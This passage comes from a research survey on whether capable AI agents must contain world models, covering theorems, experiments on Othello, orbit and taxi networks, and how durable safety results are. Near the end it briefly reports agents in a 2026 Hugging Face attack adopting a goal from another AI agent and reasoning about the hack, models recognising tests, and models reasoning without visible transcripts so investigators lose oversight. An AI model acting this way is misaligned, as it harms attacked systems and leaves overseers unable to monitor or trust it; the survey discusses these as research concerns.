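Shai and colleagues had predicted these patterns from an existing theorem about prediction. If a recurrent network predicts the next symbol as well as possible, its memory must contain everything about the past that helps predict the whole future. The theorem suits language models better than theorems about agents do, because it is about good prediction, which pretraining rewards. But it assumes optimal prediction, and its consequences for transformers are less clear, since a transformer can look back at the whole passage and needn't carry a summary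 forward.

The theorem also doesn't determine how a network represents the belief states. A hand-built transformer solves the three-digit process perfectly without representing them linearly. Trained networks do represent them linearly, but this is a finding about training and doesn't follow from the proof.

The experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process generated the networks' entire language, so the result may not carry over to English. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) partly addresses this objection. Its experiments put artificial sequences in the prompts of ordinary open-source language models. The belief states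 were linearly decodable, and changing them changed the models' predictions. However, the next symbol's probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the interventions may have worked only by changing those probabilities. The sequences also came from processes chosen for their low randomness.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force that applied far beyond planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error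 from assuming the planet had not moved.

They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the force poorly at the other points. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and had a program search for a formula to match its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them correct. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

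That comparison is not quite fair. A planet that is tiny compared with its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so its orbit doesn't reveal its mass, which affects the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. More importantly, the network also failed in our own solar system, where they had rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter, and when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

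The same team tested Othello networks and found that they often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to output whole boards, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of next moves. They conclude that such networks recover only enough of the board to predict the next move. But one of their results complicates this conclusion. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves could later tell which colour had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch, so learning to predict moves had taught it something about the board that helped with a different question.

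*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to learn the law of gravity to choices in the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. Even after training, a linear readout of the tokens' coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86. A network whose representation of position is this distorted can't calculate distances accurately, so it can't apply a law that depends on them.

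Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. The networks learned to fit ellipses to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. When the networks received only the most recent positions, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newtonian force in them. Over short time steps, a planet's last two positions determine the next one, so a network without the whole curve has to learn how the planet accelerates.

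These experiments give little support to the idea that a model that predicts well will learn the laws behind its data. Both Kepler's and Newton's methods predict orbits, and the length of the network's input determined which one it learned. The training task did not require Newton's more general method. The orbit network also never took an action, so it is not a counterexample to a theorem about agents.

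### Language models and working agents

Language models are trained on text about Othello, Manhattan, gravity and much else, and people now use them as agents. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged further clues consistently only 21 per cent of the time. The other models scored between 8 and 53 per cent on the same test. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current models.

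In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. They asked the models to fill in the remaining values of the force without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models had certainly read Newton's law, so the test shows that they didn't recognise when to use it, not that they didn't know it. The test was also small, with only five solar systems.

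For agents, the most relevant question is whether a language model can predict the effects of its actions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called WebDreamer in which a language model imagines the result of each possible click on a web page before choosing one. It did substantially better than agents that only reacted to the page. But the survey also reports that such predictions become much less accurate as the model looks further ahead. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) lists related failures, such as invalid actions, losing track of the current state and short-sighted planning. It suggests that predicting the next token may not be enough for some long plans, but warns against drawing general conclusions about language models from its results.

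Developers have started to train language models directly to predict how environments respond to actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes rewarding models for correctly predicting what happens after an action, in simulated household tasks and in conversations with simulated users. The trained models learned to predict the meaning of the next state rather than its exact wording, and to consider several possible user replies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls world modelling a crucial missing piece and presents a language model that simulates the environments agents work in.

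*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites Richens and colleagues' theorem to support this, but the theorem makes the missing world model harder to explain. If today's agents met the theorem's conditions, their choices would already determine a world model, and nobody would need to add one. If a world model really is missing, the agents don't yet meet those conditions. The agents may instead have the information but be unable to use it to look ahead, which the theorem allows.

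### Next-token accuracy and deep goals

A network can predict the next token very accurately without being competent in the sense that Richens and colleagues require, because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on one move in a thousand, it gets through 1,000 moves only 37 per cent of the time. Many mistakes aren't fatal, but recovering from one requires knowing what to do in an unfamiliar position, and most of the taxi networks couldn't do that when they faced detours.

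The taxi networks resemble the theorem's agents more than most predictors do, because each route has a goal, its destination. But reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, however many turns it takes, and at that depth the theorem's formula sets no limit on the error. The networks' success on ordinary trips therefore does not guarantee that an outsider could recover the street map from their choices.

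The networks didn't do well on every goal, even at depth 1. Vafa and colleagues found that 96 to 99 per cent of routes were valid on trips like those in each network's training data, but the share fell to between 65 and 80 per cent when they drew the start and destination at random from all the intersections. A network that always fails on some trips doesn't meet the theorem's premise.

The taxi experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows how easily a system can seem to meet the premise when the test trips resemble the training trips. Nayebi's version, which uses average performance, has the same limitation, because shortest routes seldom test whether an agent knows where a wrong turn leads.

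The theorem also implies that if the model recovered from an agent's answers is wrong by more than the error limit, the agent must do badly on some goal within the stated depth. The detours fit this pattern, although the proof uses different goals. But almost no experiment could refute the theorem, because anyone who finds a capable system without a world model can conclude that it would have failed some untested task. Such findings still matter for predictions about real systems, because they show how competent a system can be without an accurate world model.

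The text that language models train on resembles the random walks more than the shortest routes in that it includes mistakes, corrections and unusual cases. But it covers some subjects far more thoroughly than others. If the taxi and Othello results carry over, a language model should have a good forward model of common programming errors, which people have described online in many forms, and a much worse one of a company's private software. Someone who tested it only on routine requests might not notice the difference until a request went wrong.

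## Whether independence from architecture makes a result last

Developers have already replaced many of the language models in the experiments on consistency and world models, and most of the networks that learned Othello or the streets of Manhattan were made for a single paper. A proof about competent agents applies to any system that meets its assumptions, including systems not yet built. People preparing for very powerful AI have to decide how much this difference matters, because they don't know what kind of system it will be.

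### The case for work that mentions no architecture

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described the difficulty as nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on a way to make one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger comes from another kind, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

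A theorem that applies to any architecture does not become obsolete just because architectures change. People still try to repair Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, although the control systems of that time had little in common with neural networks.

Agent foundations researchers study what goals, beliefs and optimisation are in any system. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth describes a group of them who claim that nobody is likely to make substantive progress on aligning AI without first answering questions such as how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. He also argues that safety work needs definitions that hold up under optimisation pressure. For example, someone who searches a trained network for a hidden optimiser using a rough definition may miss one that doesn't fit it. Some of these researchers, including Nate Soares, expect safety methods found by trial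 and error to stop working suddenly as AI becomes more capable.

Ord restated his argument in *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 years to 100. If it arrives in 2035, he points out, AI's core technologies may have changed as much by then as they did in the nine years before 2026, a period that began before transformers existed. He is therefore less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world, and he lists foundational research among the projects that can produce good results after some years. The list also includes founding organisations, writing books and training students, so it supports many kinds of slow work, not theorems in particular.

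### The case for working on present methods

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people should concentrate on prosaic AGI, his term for artificial general intelligence built without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10 per cent and thought developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers could start at once because proposals for making such a system safe depended only weakly on details such as the network's architecture. He also guessed that an hour of safety work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, the case in which present methods are most likely to have produced it. If the chance of such an early arrival were 20 per cent, that case would account for 71 per cent of the importance of safety work.

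Christiano also put a limit on how much knowing AI's form in advance would increase the value of safety work. Suppose AI could take one of three forms, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and each needs a completely different safety method. Someone who works on the most likely form will be right half the time, so knowing the answer would only double the value of their work. In general, knowing multiplies the value by at most one over the probability of the most likely form. This limit is low if there are few possibilities, but with twenty equally likely forms it would be a factor of 20. Christiano thought that only large architectural decisions were likely to be critical and that there were not many of those.

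His bet on present methods has done well, since the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained partly with reinforcement learning. But he pictured systems that learned to play games or ran companies for profit, and did not describe a model that first learns to predict text. Even a correct guess about the general method can leave out much of what safety researchers later need to know.

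*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, roughly estimates how long present methods will last. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance is nine more years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. These figures fit a formula in which something T years old survives another t years with probability T/(T + t), which is 9/12 after three years. The estimate uses only the technology's age. A revolutionary advance also needn't replace earlier methods, since transformers are a form of deep learning. Work on networks trained by gradient descent may therefore outlast work on transformers.

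A theorem can still disappoint in the other ways Ord listed. It may be about the wrong risk, or somebody else may prove it anyway. Ord also mentioned research that would be easier with later tools. This now applies to mathematics, where a machine may soon need only an afternoon for a proof that takes a person a year today. Levine had one AI model write about 200 pages of open problems in a night and asked another to check them.

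Another reason to start early is that some work has to proceed in stages, each depending on the last. Ord compares this to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. He was least certain of this reason, because his business examples suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. The world-model theorems developed on a similar timescale. Richens and Everitt published theirs in 2024, the version for general agents followed in 2025, and others had weakened its assumptions by 2026.

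Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, has said that too little time remains for it to have much effect. Others reply that AI researchers could one day finish what people leave half done. A critic of that reply agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful because it takes time away from monitoring existing systems and working on regulation. Shah finds it plausible that researchers will learn something about real AI systems from selection theorems, but he is more excited about studying particular routes by which developers might reach advanced AI.

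### Proofs, premises and interpretations

A correct proof stays correct, but a published proof may have been wrong from the start. Levine reports that an AI model found a gap in the proof of a theorem by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a computer has since checked the proof of one version. The gap was in the original proof and did not arise from any later change in the world, and a better initial check would have caught it.

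A proof stays valid whether or not it describes anything real. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, contrasts science, where a theory has to predict new observations, with mathematics, where the axioms need not reflect reality, and places agent foundations in neither category. A prediction about AI needs both a proof and a system that meets the proof's premises. Developers change their systems constantly, and a change can make a system fit the premises better, as when they train a base language model to complete long tasks.

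The interpretation of a theorem can also fail while its proof and premises do not change. Yudkowsky published his essay on coherence in 2017, and a year later Shah showed that even a twitching robot maximises some utility function. Richens and colleagues first announced that general agents "need" world models, then changed the word to "contain". Conant and Ashby's proof is still correct, but their title overstated the result from the start. These interpretations lasted no longer than most experimental findings about language models.

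### What each result assumes

The table lists the main theorems, with one development that would stop each from applying.

| Result | What it assumes about the system | What it assumes about the tasks | A change that would break the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Its preferences obey four axioms | It chooses between lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes | Continued learning that alters its preferences |
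| Gustafsson's money pump for completeness | It foresees every offer and ignores what it has turned down | Any possible series of offers counts | A memory of past refusals that guides its choices |
| Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem | It acts optimally, with no memory beyond its current state | Only the final state has value | Scores for individual steps |
| Conant and Ashby's theorem | It is optimal, as simple as possible and sees the system's state | It must keep one outcome predictable | A partial view of its surroundings |
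| Wentworth's repaired version | It is optimal and stores as little as possible | Tasks are varied and become clear only after the evidence has gone | Storage so cheap that it keeps everything |
| Richens and Everitt's causal theorem | It has low regret after every change in a large set, and knows what has changed | It makes one decision, which doesn't alter the conditions that determine its score | Having to discover the changes for itself |
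| Richens and colleagues' theorem on general agents | It has low regret on every goal up to some depth, sees everything and never acts at random | Goals have many steps, and the environment is fixed and reversible | Narrow training, or other agents that keep changing the environment |
| Nayebi's average-case theorems | It has low regret on average | The evaluation contains enough clear-cut bets | Use on tasks unlike the evaluation |
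| The prediction theorem that Shai and colleagues used | It predicts optimally and keeps a running memory | It must predict the next symbol | Training that rewards results instead of prediction |

Replacing the transformer with another kind of network would leave nearly every row unchanged. It might improve the fit of the last row if the new network kept a running memory. The changes that matter are in what developers add to a network, how they train it and what people use it for.

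Memory, for example, helps some of these arguments and harms others. An agent that keeps notes can follow Thornley's rule and avoid the money pump used to argue for completeness. The notes also help it perform well when it can't see everything, which brings it closer to meeting the premises of the theorems on world models. But if it keeps a full transcript of everything it has seen, Wentworth's repaired theorem no longer implies that it has condensed the evidence into a model.

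Continued learning makes it harder to say which system a theorem describes. Recovering a world model from an agent in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes up to 10,000 questions, at five for each combination of state, action and next state. An agent that learned from every question would be different by the end. A copy of a software agent can be frozen and questioned instead, but the recovered model would then describe the agent only as it was when copied.

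When many copies of a model work together, we have to decide what counts as the agent. If each copy is an agent, the other copies keep altering its environment, whereas Nayebi's theorem for fully visible environments and the theorem by Richens and colleagues both assume that transition probabilities stay fixed. If the whole group is the agent, it would have a recoverable world model if it achieved enough goals, but no single copy need contain that model, so a search of one copy's activations could miss most of it. The group could also have preference gaps that none of its members has, as the two friends sharing a pizza did. Levine notes that hundreds of agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face adopted a goal that another AI agent had given them, so an analysis of any one of them alone would leave out where its goal came from.

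A general model that processes only insurance claims still meets the premise about goals, because the premise concerns how well it would do if given other goals. Training that made the model worse at everything except insurance claims would violate the premise. Training it to refuse certain requests would also violate it, strictly speaking, because refusing even one achievable goal within the required depth raises the model's failure rate δ to 1. In practice, an outsider could still recover a world model if the refusals didn't affect the either-or goals used in the proof. Refusals have less effect on average performance, since a model that refuses one goal in a hundred and is perfect at the others has an average regret of 0.01.

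### Generality against content

A result with weaker assumptions applies to more systems but usually implies less about each of them. Suppose that there are many equally likely designs for a future AI system. Ruling out half of them provides one bit of information, and in general a result that rules out a fraction r provides log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits when it applies. If it applies with probability p, its expected value is

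p × log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits.

The numbers in this comparison are invented.

| | General result | Specific result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it applies | 95% | 33% |
| Share of designs that it rules out | 1 in 10 | 3 in 4 |
| Expected information if people can tell whether it applies | 0.14 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Information if they can't tell | 0.12 bits | 0.20 bits |

If people can tell whether a result applies, the specific result is worth more than four times as much as the general one, and it would still be worth more if its chance of applying fell to 8 per cent.

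The last row is for people who can't tell whether the premises hold, so they have to leave some probability on the designs that the result would exclude. The general result lowers the combined probability of those designs from 10 per cent to 0.5, and the specific one lowers it from 75 to about 50. The specific result still reduces entropy more than the general one, but by less than twice as much, and it would reduce entropy less if its chance of applying fell below about 25 per cent. Finding out whether the premises hold would reduce entropy further, on average by 0.46 bits for the specific result and only 0.02 for the general one. Testing premises on real systems is therefore most useful for theorems with demanding premises.

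Lindy's law suggests that a result that holds only for transformers, which are about 9 years old, would have a 9/(9 + 18), or 33 per cent, chance of still applying after 18 years. On that estimate, someone who expects powerful AI within a decade gives up little by studying transformers. A finding about one company's model would fall to a 33 per cent chance much sooner.

Existing results lie all along this range. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers systems as different as a detective and a doorstop, and it rules out almost no internal design. Ajayi and colleagues' scores for GPT-5.4 are precise, but their results describe only three models. Adding an assumption makes a result more specific, which is often useful. Shah showed that coherence arguments imply little by themselves, but he says they imply much more if there is something like money that the agent doesn't value for its own sake.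 Such an agent has no reason to hand over money for nothing, so losing it that way counts as a mistake.

Counting bits gives all designs equal weight, but some matter more than others. A theorem that excluded only the designs that would deceive their testers might be more useful than one that excluded half of the harmless designs.

### How long the experimental findings lasted

| Study | Year | Finding | What happened next |
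|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on Othello | 2022 | Nonlinear probes could read the board from a network's activations, but linear probes did badly | In 2023 Nanda and colleagues read it with linear probes, after relabelling the discs |
| Vafa and colleagues, on seating puzzles | 2024 | Eight language models often judged equivalent clues inconsistently | Developers have since released several generations of models |
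| Shai and colleagues, on belief states | 2024 | Networks tracked hidden states in small artificial processes | In 2026 other researchers questioned whether this carries over to English, and others found belief states in ordinary models |
| Mazeika and colleagues, on preferences | 2025 | Larger models chose more consistently | In 2026 Ajayi and colleagues found the largest GPT-5.4 less consistent than the middle one |
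| Vafa and colleagues, on orbits | 2025 | A network predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity | In 2026 Liu and colleagues traced this to the network's design |
| Hägele and colleagues, on errors | 2026 | Errors became more scattered as reasoning grew longer | The models dated from 2025, so newer ones were available on publication |
| Ajayi and colleagues, on improved options | 2026 | Reasoning made GPT-5.4's choices more consistent | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra appeared the same year |

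The challenges came after one or two years. Levine's survey, dated September 2026, gives an idea of how quickly the models change. Levine wrote the first draft with Claude Opus 4 and revised later drafts with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

In most rows, later work left the original measurements alone and corrected the conclusions people had drawn from them. Linear probes of the kind that Li and colleagues used did fail, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the network had no linear representation of the board. Experimental findings therefore last in much the same way as theorems. The measurement remains true of the system measured, but people can still dispute whether it applies to the next system and what it shows.

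Findings about small networks are easier to recheck than findings about commercial models. Anyone can train another Othello network and repeat the experiment with a better probe, as Nanda and colleagues' correction shows. If a company withdraws a language model, nobody outside the company can check whether an odd result came from the model or from the test.

### Whether test procedures last longer than results

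Some alignment researchers argue that the lasting product of an experiment is its design. A good study of today's models shows which questions are worth asking, and people who know how to set it up, or their AI coding assistants, can rerun it on a different kind of system. They expect even some training techniques to carry over, such as getting a model to confess in its last turn to anything it did wrong.

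Several tests of consistency and world models can be repeated on new systems whatever their architecture. Anyone can offer a new model a slightly better generator and check whether it still prefers the kayak. Vafa and colleagues' comparison of two routes to the same intersection works on any system that continues sequences, and their Othello experiments used the same idea. The procedure for recovering a world model needs only an agent that accepts goals, and the proof gives the size of the error for any agent that is competent enough. The best evidence that such tests last is probably the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes about half the time. Levine reports that it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. The systems changed greatly in that period, but the definition still allowed people to compare them.

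Applying a definition to a new system takes test materials, though, and those go out of date. Measuring a time horizon requires tasks at least as long as the horizon, so testers have to keep writing longer ones. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used MMLU scores to represent capability, but these can't distinguish between new models once they all get nearly full marks. Ajayi and colleagues used one commercial model to write their variants and another to check them, so anyone repeating the study in a few years may have to use different models and get a slightly different test. Published questions can also end up in a later model's training data.

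Procedures depend on assumptions, just as theorems do. Asking a system to choose between A and B works only if the system answers questions. Hägele and colleagues' measure needs a known right answer, and a probe needs access to the network's activations. A money-pump test for systems without memory could give misleading results for a system that records its refusals. As models learn to recognise tests, a procedure can also stop measuring how they behave elsewhere, and this wouldn't be apparent from the scores alone.

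The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a method can become obsolete. The investigators read transcripts in which the agents had reasoned in ordinary language about how to carry out the hack. Levine warns that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. Investigators will still ask what those models were trying to do, but they will need another way to find out.
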